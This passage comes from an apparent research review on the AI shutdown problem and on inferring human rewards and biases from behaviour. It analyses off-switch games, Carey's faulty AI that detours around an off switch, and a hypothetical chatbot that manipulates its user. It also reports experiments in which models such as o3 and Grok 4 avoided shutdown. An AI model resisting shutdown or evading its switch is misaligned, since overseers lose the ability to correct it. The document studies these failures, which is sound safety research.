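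Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person who makes forced choices in this way will look like someone with limited rationality, and will look noisier when the two scales conflict. Their earlier result implies that an AI with no uncertainty will never defer to such a person. An uncertain AI may still defer, but the apparent noise weakens its incentive to do so.

They trace the problem to how developers collect training data for chat assistants. People usually have to pick one of two answers, a procedure they call "flawed from the start". They propose letting people say that they can't compare two options, and having the AI learn several scales instead of one. This restores part of the original theorem. If the person is rational, letting them decide is never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better overall once the AI takes every scale into account.

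That is a weaker guarantee than Theorem 1, because other actions can meet the same standard. The person in the example, if allowed to, would say the two flats are not comparable and would stay where they are. An AI that moved them without asking would give them less light but more quiet, so its choice would not be dominated either.

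## Designs whose obedience depends less on a correct model of the human

In the off-switch game, the AI consults the person only if it expects them to be right often enough. Several designs rely less on that expectation. One learns from the person's orders in a way that doesn't depend on how noisy those orders are, and others reward obedience directly, whatever the AI believes about the person.

### Orders as evidence

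In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order from a person at every step and decides whether to follow it. Each available action has features, such as the speed and comfort of a route, and the person's reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights, θ, and is noisily rational in giving orders. The robot has to infer θ from those orders.

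Unlike the AI in the off-switch game, this robot hears the person's decision before making its own, loses no reward by hearing it, and can ignore it. Milli and colleagues measure the robot's obedience (the probability that it follows an order) and its autonomy advantage (the average extra reward it gains over a robot that follows every order). A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so any gain must come from disobeying.

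The best possible robot computes its average estimate of θ from the orders so far and takes the action that scores highest under that average. If its model is right, its autonomy advantage is never negative. Milli and colleagues prove that it obeys every order if and only if the person is rational. A rational person always orders the best action, so the robot can discard any weights under which some order, including the latest, was not the best. The latest order is then best under all the remaining weights, and so under their average. If the person sometimes errs, the robot's estimate still converges on the true weights, provided it gave them some probability at the start. From then on, it obeys only correct orders.

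The robot therefore becomes less obedient to a fallible person as it learns. Milli and colleagues saw this in simulations with ten actions and ten features. The more mistakes people made, the more the robot eventually gained from ignoring them, but the longer it took to learn what they wanted.

### Why the noise level cancels out

The best robot needs to know β. Milli and colleagues compare it with a simpler robot that uses maximum likelihood, picking the weights that make the observed orders most probable and ignoring its prior beliefs. Their Theorem 5 shows that this robot takes the same actions whatever β it assumes.

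Write φ(a) for the features of action a. A noisily rational person orders a with probability proportional to

exp(θ·φ(a)/β)

As with U/β in the off-switch game, only the ratio θ/β matters. The orders therefore determine a best-fitting ratio, η̂, which is the same for every assumed β. A robot that assumes a noise level of β′ estimates the weights as

θ̂ = β′η̂

Changing β′ only rescales the weights, so the highest-scoring action stays the same. The robot here only has to rank its actions after hearing the order, whereas in the off-switch game the AI has to predict the person's mistakes before hearing from them, so a wrong β can change its move.

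The best robot doesn't have this protection, because β determines how far an order should shift its beliefs. Suppose it believes that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise, and the person orders it not to act. If it assumes β is 5, the order lowers the probability that the action is good to 0.24, and it obeys. If it assumes β is 50, the probability falls only to 0.66, and it acts. The maximum-likelihood robot obeys in both cases, since the person is always more likely to give that order if the action is bad.

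If the best robot assumes β is 50 when it is really 5, it takes an action worth −5.2 on average. If β is really 50, the maximum-likelihood robot passes up an average gain of 3.1 because it ignores good evidence it had before the order.

The maximum-likelihood robot is also more obedient at the start. It follows the first order whenever some robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. However, no maximum-likelihood estimate exists after a single order, because larger weights always make that order more probable. Milli and colleagues solve this by capping the size of the weights, but their proof of Theorem 5 does not account for the cap. A cap on θ allows larger values of θ/β when the assumed β is small, so the assumed β can still affect the robot's actions while the cap is in force.

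More importantly, the theorem covers only errors about the amount of noise. If a person has a negative β, meaning they choose worse options more often than better ones, the best-fitting weights have the wrong sign and the robot pursues the opposite of what the person wants. If the weak-willed dieter always orders cake, the robot concludes that they want cake, whatever positive β it assumes. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not noisily rational and call for work on other models.

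### Missing features and a test for them

The robot may also be wrong about what people could care about. Suppose it assumes that the passenger's reward is a weight times a single feature, speed, which is −1 for slow, 0 for medium and 1 for fast. A positive weight makes fast best and a negative weight makes slow best, but no weight makes medium better than both. The robot will refuse an order to drive at medium speed however often the passenger repeats it.

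In the simulations, robots that lacked some relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes earned less reward than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still eventually gained the full autonomy advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

They also propose a test based on the maximum-likelihood robot's early obedience. The robot follows its first ten orders regardless, and checks for each one whether it would have followed that order if it had received no others. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass. If the robot fails noticeably often, it concludes that its model is missing something and obeys every order from then on. In simulation, this robot earned more reward than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features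 were missing, and just as much when they were not.

The test is useful because the robot defers when its model fits badly, even if the robot has no evidence that the person is reliable. But the test detects only orders that the model can't explain. The dieter's orders for cake pass the test because a love of cake explains them perfectly.

### Errors in the AI's own reward function

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, adapts the same set-up to examine what happens if programmers make a mistake in the AI's reward function. The AI trusts the person's judgement, assuming that they give the best order at least 99% of the time. The person's θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the AI can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. With probability 0.1, a sign error turns the formula for the risky option into 2 + 52θ.

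| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky option, according to the faulty AI | 2 | 54 |

The faulty AI takes the risky option whatever the person orders, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5% of games the AI is faulty and θ is 1, which loses 50 and reduces the average by 2.5. No other case gives more than 2, so the average cannot exceed 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, and no order from the person can make the game worth playing.

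Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because the faulty AI still expects to gain by carrying on. Carey then considers an AI with a hard-coded shutdown, which takes effect on command whatever the AI has inferred. The person can order the safe option at the start and shut down any AI that takes the risky one. A working AI earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

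This fails if the AI can avoid the place where the switch works. The faulty AI expects people to press the switch by mistake at least occasionally, so it takes another route, which brings back the loss of 50. Carey tries rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even a working AI shuts itself down and achieves nothing. If the reward equals what the AI would have expected from carrying on, the result depends on trivial details. The faulty AI lets the person shut it down if the detour gives slightly less reward than the direct route, but it takes the detour if it can gain a little by reusing the switch's parts.

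In Carey's game, the faulty AI would obey if it allowed for a sign error in its reward function and gave that error enough probability beforehand. Suppose it gives a sign error a probability of 10% and expects one order in 200 to be wrong. If its function were correct, the person would order the safe option only by mistake, so an order for the safe option raises the probability of a sign error to about 92%, and the AI obeys. If the AI starts at 0.1%, the same order raises the probability only to about 9%, and the AI still takes the risky option.

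Carey answers that a sign error is only one of many possible mistakes. The discount rate or the starting probabilities may also be wrong. To be safe, an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and designers would have to specify that uncertainty correctly. Reasoning about all possible worlds and reward functions is also intractable, so a real system would use approximations, which could introduce further errors.

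Carey's counterexample to the ten-order test involves an error of this kind. Suppose an AI can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, treats them as a single action, and always carries it out in the bad way. The person orders the good action every time, and the AI records each order as matching its prediction. It passes the test and then does the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the AI will never shut down. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The AI would also need to have no incentive to remove the module.

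### Ranking obedience above inferred wants

Another approach is to make obedience something the AI values in itself. Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility with two entries. The first is 1 if the AI follows the person's instruction about shutting down and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the value of the task, which the AI considers only when its options tie on the first.

A large bonus for obedience would not have the same effect. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 30, the AI will give up three tasks to obey, but not four. An infinite bonus fails because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so the AI could not rank good work above bad. Benavoli and colleagues also advise designers to build in the first entry rather than have the AI learn it. If the training data omits the person's instructions, the AI learns to prefer whichever state, on or off, people chose more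 often.

The AI doesn't need β to decide whether to shut down. But Benavoli and colleagues assume that the shutdown instruction is simple enough for anyone to understand, so human error never affects it. If someone misreads the buttons, or a toddler alone in a driverless car presses the red one, the AI obeys, however badly this affects the task.

They acknowledge that strict priorities can make an AI useless. Driving always involves some risk of killing someone, so an AI that ranks "do not kill" first might refuse to drive out for coffee. They consider shutdown easier, because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. But their model takes the instruction as given and leaves out time, so it doesn't rule out an AI that acts early to prevent the instruction, or one that takes Carey's detour. They leave how to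 build such a system to future work.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the AI five separate rewards. In order of weight, they are for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing the task. The task reward has an upper and a lower limit, so finite weights are enough. Suppose it lies between −10 and 10, and the weights are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first reward from +1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 200. The last three rewards combined could add back at most 190, so the AI always waits.

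An AI designed to always ask before acting does so however irrational the person is and whatever each side knows. This removes the dependence on β, and also the odd result of Garber and colleagues that a better-informed user may get fewer chances to refuse. But the design gives up the value that the AI could have gained by acting alone. In the file-deletion game, always asking loses 0.75 on average. In the running example, waiting for someone who answers at random loses half the value of acting. The person also has to approve every action.

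Nayebi extends the guarantee to an AI that learns these rewards imperfectly. In a single round, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the size of its errors. The version for many rounds is much weaker than it looks. Let γ be the weight the AI gives to the next round compared with the current one, and α₄ the weight on avoiding irreversible changes. The theorem relies on a safety margin that is smaller than α₄ but must exceed 8α₄γ/(1 − γ). This is possible only if γ is below one ninth, so the theorem applies only to an AI that gives little weight to future rounds. Even with γ at one tenth, the bound on the probability of failure includes a factor that reaches 11,111 after five rounds.

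### What the person still has to do

Nayebi also proves that an AI can satisfy the single-round conditions for obedience and still leave the person worse off on average. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi relies on a condition that Carey and Everitt (2023) call vigilance in *Human Control*. A person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever stopping has a higher expected value than continuing, given what they know. They may also request it when continuing would be better. The overcautious person in the previous section is vigilant because they catch every bad action, even though they also stop half of the good ones. Waiting for them does some good on average, though less than acting at once would.

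Carey and Everitt prove that an AI does the person no harm on average if it obeys shutdown requests, keeps the person vigilant, and is cautious, meaning that shutting it down does no harm on average. The last condition rules out an AI that makes itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person would not dare switch it off.

They also define a looser property, shutdown alignment, for an AI that shuts down whenever a vigilant person would have to request it, whether or not the actual person does. Imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user into saying the opposite of what they want, works out what they really want, and then does the opposite of what they say. It is shutdown aligned, though the user has no control over it. Carey and Everitt show that a shutdown-aligned AI must also keep the person vigilant and obey the shutdown requests they make if four conditions hold:

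1. The AI does not shut down in every case.
2. Its decision reliably determines whether it shuts down.
3. If the person might request shutdown or fail to be vigilant, the AI can never rule out that shutdown is the better option for them.
4. It is cautious.

The third condition is uncertainty about what the human wants, which also gives the AI its reason to defer in the off-switch game. An AI that is confident about what someone wants can be shutdown aligned and still ignore them. If the chatbot's user changed their mind and wanted only to be obeyed, the chatbot would keep doing the opposite of what they said, and they would be better off with it switched off.

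Carey and Everitt give conditions that guarantee shutdown alignment for an AI in an assistance game. The AI must know for certain what the person wants, know everything the person has seen, and control its own shutdown. The person must never request shutdown unnecessarily. These conditions are hard to combine with the four above, because an AI that knows all this can usually tell whether shutdown is better.

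Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises the task reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. Obedience can be defined without knowing what the person wants, though the AI needs to understand what counts as shutting down, which is difficult if it has delegated work to other systems. Vigilance and caution depend on the person's true reward function. They point out that a designer who knew that function could simply have the AI maximise it. The designer can't infer it from behaviour alone, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Carey and Everitt suggest substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects, but do not show that these are good enough.

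### Doubts about how serious the problem is

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that researchers have not shown that shutdown is hard to achieve in the cases that matter most, where an AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A common argument is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an AI may have many goals at once, including respect for people's wishes, and that a catastrophe would hinder many of them.

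The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on will try to prevent anyone from pressing its off switch. Thorstad objects that the proof concerns what the agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting it has found, but prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing would be dangerous, which is the reasoning behind the off-switch game.

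The experimental evidence is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad notes that nothing harmful was at stake, and that in a separate test by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once they were told how to comply.

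The dog example doesn't cover Carey's sign error. The faulty AI counts the catastrophe as a gain, so evidence that θ is 1 makes it more willing to go ahead. But Carey chose the 10% chance of a sign error as an illustration. Thorstad's objection that the case for concern needs further assumptions, and evidence for them, also applies to calculations like Carey's. They show how an error would affect an AI's obedience, but not how common the error is.

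Thorstad also argues that designs for safe shutdown can greatly reduce performance. One such design, which needs no model of the person, trains an agent to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that it has no reason to resist being switched off. In Thorstad's example, an agent collects coins on a grid for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent trained this way presses it only some of the time, even if the extra three steps were worth a thousand coins. That would be a reasonable precaution if the person might want to stop the agent after two steps, but if they would have been happy to let it continue, the agent collects fewer coins for no benefit.

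## Simulated experiments on learning biases from data

Designs that work without a model of human error have drawbacks, and nobody can write down a fully correct model by hand. An AI might instead learn the model from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) appear to have been the first to test this directly, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated people whose wants and biases they had chosen, and measured how much of those wants a learner could recover without being told about the biases.

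Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning a person's rationality and reward from behaviour alone, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. Both of their algorithms assume a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Algorithm 1 also needs some tasks with known rewards, while Algorithm 2 assumes the person is close to optimal.

### Running a planner backwards

The simulated people, called demonstrators, walk around a 14-by-14 grid. Seven squares carry rewards or penalties, walls block some of the rest, and any step may accidentally go sideways. The learner receives a map of the walls, along with the demonstrator's whole policy, which gives the probability of each move from every square.

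Of the six basic demonstrators, one planned optimally. Two discounted the future hyperbolically. The naive one stopped at small rewards on the way to large ones, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. A myopic demonstrator looked only a few steps ahead. An overconfident one underestimated the chance of slipping and walked right beside penalties, and an underconfident one made long detours around penalties it would rarely have hit. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose its moves by the formula for noisy rationality, making twelve demonstrators in all.

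The learner represents the planner with a neural network that imitates value iteration, a standard planning method. Value iteration gives every square a value and updates it repeatedly, adding the reward on the square to the value of the best square within reach. After enough rounds, the best policy is to walk towards higher values. The network runs ten rounds, but it learns from data how to combine each square with its neighbours, so it can also represent someone who plans badly.

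Training changes the network's weights in small steps until its output resembles the demonstrator's policy. The same method works backwards. If the weights stay fixed, the learner can adjust its guess about the rewards until the output matches the policy. Algorithm 1 does one and then the other:

1. On 7,000 grids with known rewards, train the network to reproduce the demonstrator's policies.
2. On 1,000 other grids, keep the network fixed and work backwards from the policies to the rewards.

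Algorithm 2 has 8,000 policies from the demonstrator and no known rewards:

1. Simulate an optimal agent on 7,000 random grids, and train the network to reproduce its policies.
2. Keep the network fixed and work backwards to a first guess at the rewards behind the demonstrator's policies.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together to fit those policies better.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a noisily rational agent and then kept it fixed, which amounts to assuming a planner. They scored each learner by planning optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measuring the true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum possible. Each score averages ten runs with different random seeds. The first column below gives the paper's label for each learner. The averages for noise-free and noisy demonstrators are calculated from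 the paper's scores for individual demonstrators.

| Label | Planner | Reward, noise-free (%) | Reward, noisy (%) | Reward, all twelve (%) | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Network, assumed optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 | 61.3 |
| Boltzmann | Network, assumed noisily rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 | 59.8 |
| Algorithm 1 | Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 62.0 |
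| Joint w/ init | Network, learned with the rewards from an optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| Joint w/o init | Network, learned with the rewards without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| VI | Exact value iteration | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 | 25.7 |

### Good predictions and useless rewards

Without the optimal start, joint training infers rewards so poorly that an AI planning for them would earn only 2.6% of what was available. Yet when Shah and colleagues changed the walls and kept the rewards where they were, this learner made the best predictions of behaviour for all twelve demonstrators. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, compared with 63.6% for joint training with the optimal start.

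Armstrong and Mindermann proved that useless planner-reward pairs can fit behaviour perfectly, but not that a real learner would settle on one. This learner settled on something similar. It scored 2.6% for every demonstrator, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had little to do with what the demonstrators wanted. It probably did not find the negated pair, because an AI pursuing negated rewards would seek out penalties and should score far below zero.

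Selecting between these learners by predictive accuracy would favour the one with the useless rewards. The other learner avoids this failure because its planner starts close to optimal. Nothing in the training objective keeps the planner there, but training changes it in small steps, so it ends up near where it began. The assumption that people are nearly optimal is therefore built into the starting weights, and a more thorough search for a better fit might undo it.

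### What approximate planning costs

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases helps, but that replacing an exact planner with a neural network loses far more than this gains. Their evidence comes from the optimal demonstrator. A learner with exact value iteration recovered 98.1% of the reward from it, and Algorithm 1 recovered 86.9%. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but in its table that score belongs to "Coord w/ init", a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards alternately. "Joint w/ init", which matches the description of Algorithm 2, scored 88.5%.)

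The comparison reverses when the demonstrator's only bias is noise. Exact value iteration then recovers only 8.7%, while Algorithm 1 recovers 91.4%. The network that assumes optimality recovers 8.5%, about the same as the exact planner, so the poor result comes from the assumption rather than the approximation. A learner that doesn't allow for noise presumably has to treat each mistake as something the demonstrator wanted.

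The claim therefore holds for noise-free demonstrators, where exact planning is about nine points ahead on average, but fails for most of the noisy ones. Across all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner does worse than both learned planners and worse than assuming noisy rationality. Giving the exact planner a suitable amount of noise would have been a better test, but Shah and colleagues did not do this.

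The benefit of learning biases also depends on noise. Without noise, learning the planner does about as well as assuming the demonstrator is optimal, even though five of the six demonstrators are biased. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a biased demonstrator usually still reaches the best square, and an AI that knows where that square is can go there and stay. Their score is therefore a weak test of the inferred reward, since an AI can score well while being wrong about every other square.

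Algorithm 1 has a clear advantage when the demonstrator is noisy. It recovers 98.5% and 98.8% from the two noisy hyperbolic demonstrators, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for a learner that assumes noisy rationality. Joint training's advantage is much less clear. Someone who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy, and picked the matching standard assumption, would average 85.7%, against 86.4% for joint training, so most of what joint training learned may have been whether there was any noise.

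### Biases that reveal more about rewards

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan mainly used small environments, so most of their simulations avoided approximate planning and the learner could calculate the exact probability of every candidate reward function. One set of environments had ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. Each bias changed one part of value iteration, such as the probability that a person assigns to good outcomes or the number of steps they look ahead.

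When the learner had a correct model of the bias and 30 steps of behaviour, all but one of the biases made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength. The researchers had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. The exception was a bias that distorts how people perceive gains and losses. Strong optimism helped most, followed by a tendency to treat all the possible results of an action as almost equally likely, and then noisy rationality with β at 0.1 (10 on the paper's inverted scale).

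These biases help because they make behaviour depend more on what the person wants. In one grid, a rational person detours around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward when it is worth 1 but not when it is worth nothing, so an observer can tell from their route which value it has.

A driving simulation gave a similar result. A driver had to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. The learner's average score was equivalent to giving the true weight a probability of 25%, the same as guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which raised the equivalent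 probability to about 50%.

The learner gets these benefits only if it has the right planner. If it wrongly assumed noisy rationality, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. Suppose a distant reward is equally likely to be large or small, and a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward in both cases. A learner that assumes noisy rationality might expect the person to choose the nearby reward 95% of the time if the distant one is small and 5% of the time if it is large. After seeing that choice, the learner assigns a 95% probability to the distant reward being small, but it is large half the time.

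Chan, Critch and Dragan measure such errors by log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the truth. In this example the log loss averages 1.52, compared with 0.69 for a learner that ignores the person's behaviour and stays at even odds. With 64 equally likely candidates, a learner that ignored the behaviour would have a log loss of 4.16.

An approximately correct planner was often good enough. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The same was true of a learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting the future too steeply. These results are more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorem about errors in discounting, probably because a short list of candidate rewards leaves out most of the extreme ones on which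 their worst cases depend.

The assumed amount of noise also matters when data is limited. *Human irrationality* used a fixed noise level by default, while *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a learner in gridworlds with several incorrect noise levels. Assuming slightly too much noise worked better than assuming too little, particularly with few demonstrations. A wrong noise level would only rescale the rewards if data were unlimited, but when the learner has only a few moves to learn from, assuming more noise keeps it from inferring too much from each one.

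### Skipping the planner

Some later work supports Shah and colleagues' view that the neural planner was the weak part of their method. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. They reran the gridworld benchmark 30 times, using the same total of 7,000 grids with known rewards. Their method came close to the maximum for all twelve demonstrators and at least matched Algorithm 1 on every one. Other ways of learning from data can therefore avoid the loss that Shah and colleagues measured.

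The method can learn what a demonstrator wants even from behaviour that looks like the opposite. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, and the demonstrator drew circles around a point on the opposite side of the workspace. On a scale where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the target, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.93, against 0.96 for policies trained on the true rewards. Policies from three methods that imitate the demonstrator ended up further from the target than they started. The known rewards revealed that the demonstrator was circling the wrong place, which behaviour alone could not have shown.

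This required 1,280 training tasks, each with 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. On a harder task, picking up an object and placing it somewhere, 80 training tasks with 100 labels each gave a score of 0.02. When the labels missed part of the state space, the learner sometimes inferred rewards that a policy could exploit without doing the task.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the method finds the average reward function among people who behave in a given way. This does not require knowing how people plan, but the new people must come from the same population as those in the training data. Suppose many people in the training data always eat cake, and cake is worth 1 to 80% of them and −1 to the rest. The method will then give cake a value of 0.6 for every new person who always eats it. That is the best single guess, but it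 has the wrong sign for a weak-willed dieter, and more examples of the same behaviour will not correct it.

### Learning from several people, or fixing the scale

Other studies try to do without known rewards. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that several people share one true reward function, θ. Person i perceives θ with an error εᵢ and acts on θ + εᵢ with their own level of noise. The learner estimates the shared reward, all the errors and all the noise levels together.

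Beliaev and Pedarsani tested this in a gridworld with five demonstrators and 121 combinations of error and noise, repeating each 100 times. Policies based on the inferred reward did 30.3% better on average than those from a standard method that treats all the demonstrations as coming from one expert. But they acknowledge that the learner could fit the data equally well by setting the shared reward to zero and attributing everything the demonstrators do to their individual errors. In larger tasks they discourage this by penalising large errors.

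The penalty works if people's errors tend to cancel, as they did in the gridworld because Beliaev and Pedarsani drew them at random around zero. It can fail when everyone errs in the same direction. Suppose cake is worth −1 to three people, but they overvalue it by 4, 2 and 3 and so behave as if it were worth 3, 1 and 2. The penalty is smallest if the shared value is 2 and the errors are 1, −1 and 0. The learner therefore wrongly infers that cake is good for all three and that the second person undervalues it.

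In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) estimate players' payoffs and noise levels from their behaviour in competitive games. Doubling both leaves behaviour unchanged, so they assume that the length of the vector of payoff weights is known. In simulated games with ten actions per player, a true noise level of 2 and a true vector length of 1, their method estimated the weights with an average error of 0.12 from 10,000 observations. A standard method had an error of 0.14 when given the correct noise level, 0.50 when given a noise level of 1 and 1.04 when given a noise level of 4.

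Rescaling explains almost all of the two larger errors. Halving the noise level halves the weights, which moves a vector of length 1 by 0.5, and doubling the noise level moves the vector by 1. Virk and colleagues' method avoids these errors because it starts with the correct length. They show that if the assumed length is wrong, the estimated noise is wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights are still right.

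That would be harmless for an AI that only ranks options. But in the off-switch game, an AI that assumed too large a scale would overestimate the person's noise and might bypass them when it should consult them.

A robot could also try to change how the person plans. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot requests extra demonstrations in which the person pays attention to particular features of the task. It fits one reward function to both sets of demonstrations but assumes the person is more rational about those features in the second set. The designer chooses how much more rational, so the result depends on people following the request about as well as the designer expects.

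### What simulated people leave out

Researchers use simulated people because they need to know the true reward function. Chan, Critch and Dragan considered asking real people to supply both their behaviour and their reward functions. But people's reports of what they want may also be biased, and an experimenter who corrected those reports would have to assume which biases affected them. A simulation avoids this problem because the experimenter writes the reward function. For the same reason, it can't test the assumption, made in every experiment here, that a real person's behaviour comes from a reward function and a separate planner.

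The simulated biases are also simpler than real ones. Most of the demonstrators have one bias, perhaps with some noise, and keep it in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different rules of thumb in different kinds of task. An algorithm that learned someone's planner from navigation tasks could be wrong about how they handle money, and the gridworld tests would not detect the error.

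Realistic environments do not solve this problem. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses road scenes from real driving data to study how drivers' attention affects their choices. Its method reliably recovered three attention biases across 215 combinations of settings, but the drivers were simulated and the method was given their reward function. The paper leaves learning biases and rewards together to future work.

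Simulation can also make a test look more practical than it would be with people. Biechy and colleagues simulated their test for biased users, in which an observer repeatedly makes an option fail. Sixteen rounds were enough to distinguish the biased users it can detect from unbiased ones fairly reliably. Simulated users tolerate 16 failures in a row, but Biechy and colleagues expect that real users would become frustrated, lose trust or give up. They call for a strict ban on fabricating outcomes and say that safe tests need consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify.

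## Evidence from real people and from trained assistants

Researchers who study real people need a substitute for the reward function, which they know only in simulations. Some have relied on other people's opinions about what someone wants. Others have told people what to want, or decided in advance which answers are correct. Each substitute is a normative assumption that limits what the study can show.

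### Other people's judgements as the standard

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that infers what a person wants together with several kinds of error the person might make. The person may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They may discount the future hyperbolically, with or without anticipating how this will affect their later choices, and their choices may be noisy.

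In one example, Alice sets out towards a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. If she had only wanted a donut, she could have gone to a closer branch. The learner can explain this because its model gives each restaurant one value on arrival and another a moment later. Suppose a donut is worth 10 to Alice at first and −8 afterwards, while the café is worth 2 and then 6. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, and starts five steps from the donut shop and eight from the café. At the start, the café is worth 0.82 and the donut 0.52. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 and the café 1.7. If she is naive, she sets out for the café and ends up with a donut. The learner infers that either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is naive and values the café somewhat more than the donut.

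The researchers then asked people to explain the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people saw the walker choose the café on two earlier occasions. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or, if the walker had detoured around the donut shop, avoided it. In another, 71 people saw one of the walks without that history and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the learner ranked the same three explanations highest.

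In the last experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose donuts twice and the café once, and 54% of them judged that the walker preferred the café. The learner gave this a probability of 59%. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 50 judges the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points (the paper gives 7, which is the standard error), so the result is consistent with an even split. The two percentages also measure different things, a share of people and a degree of belief. If every judge had been 59% sure that the walker preferred the café, all of them would have said so. Still, about half the judges rejected the rule that people most want whatever they choose most often.

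The real people in these experiments were judges, and the walkers they judged were only paths on a map, with no actual wants to check the judgements against. Agreement between the learner and the judges therefore shows that they use similar criteria for what counts as a mistake. As Armstrong and Mindermann argued, people can't have learned those criteria from behaviour alone. A designer may well want an AI to use them, but that choice is itself a normative assumption. If most judges believed that smokers who say they want to quit really want to smoke, a learner built to match the judges would reach the same conclusion. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for future work.

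### Telling people what to want

An experimenter who gives people a goal knows their reward function, provided they adopt the goal. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Gaurav Ghosal, Matthew Zurek and colleagues use this to measure how noisy people's behaviour is. They tell a person what each colour of square on a grid is worth and record the person's behaviour. A learning algorithm finds the noise level that makes this behaviour most probable, then uses that level to infer unknown rewards.

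It estimates a separate noise level for each type of feedback. In a demonstration, the person steers through the grid. In a comparison, they choose between two routes. In an emergency stop, they look at a robot's planned route and choose where it should halt, and the robot has no option to ignore them. The learner treats the stop as a noisily rational choice among all the possible stopping points, so it is evidence about the reward, like the other types of feedback.

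In simulations, five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions were enough to estimate the noise accurately. A learner that used the estimate did about as well as one that knew the true noise level. A learner that used a default level did much worse when people were noisier than that level, but only slightly worse when they were less noisy.

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who are unsure how noisy people's choices are to assume more noise, because a learner that assumes too little can nearly rule out the true reward after one mistake. Suppose someone chooses an option worth 1 less than the alternative. Under the true reward, a learner assigns this choice a probability of 27% if it assumes a noise level of 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 if it assumes 0.1. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever noise level the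 learner assumes.

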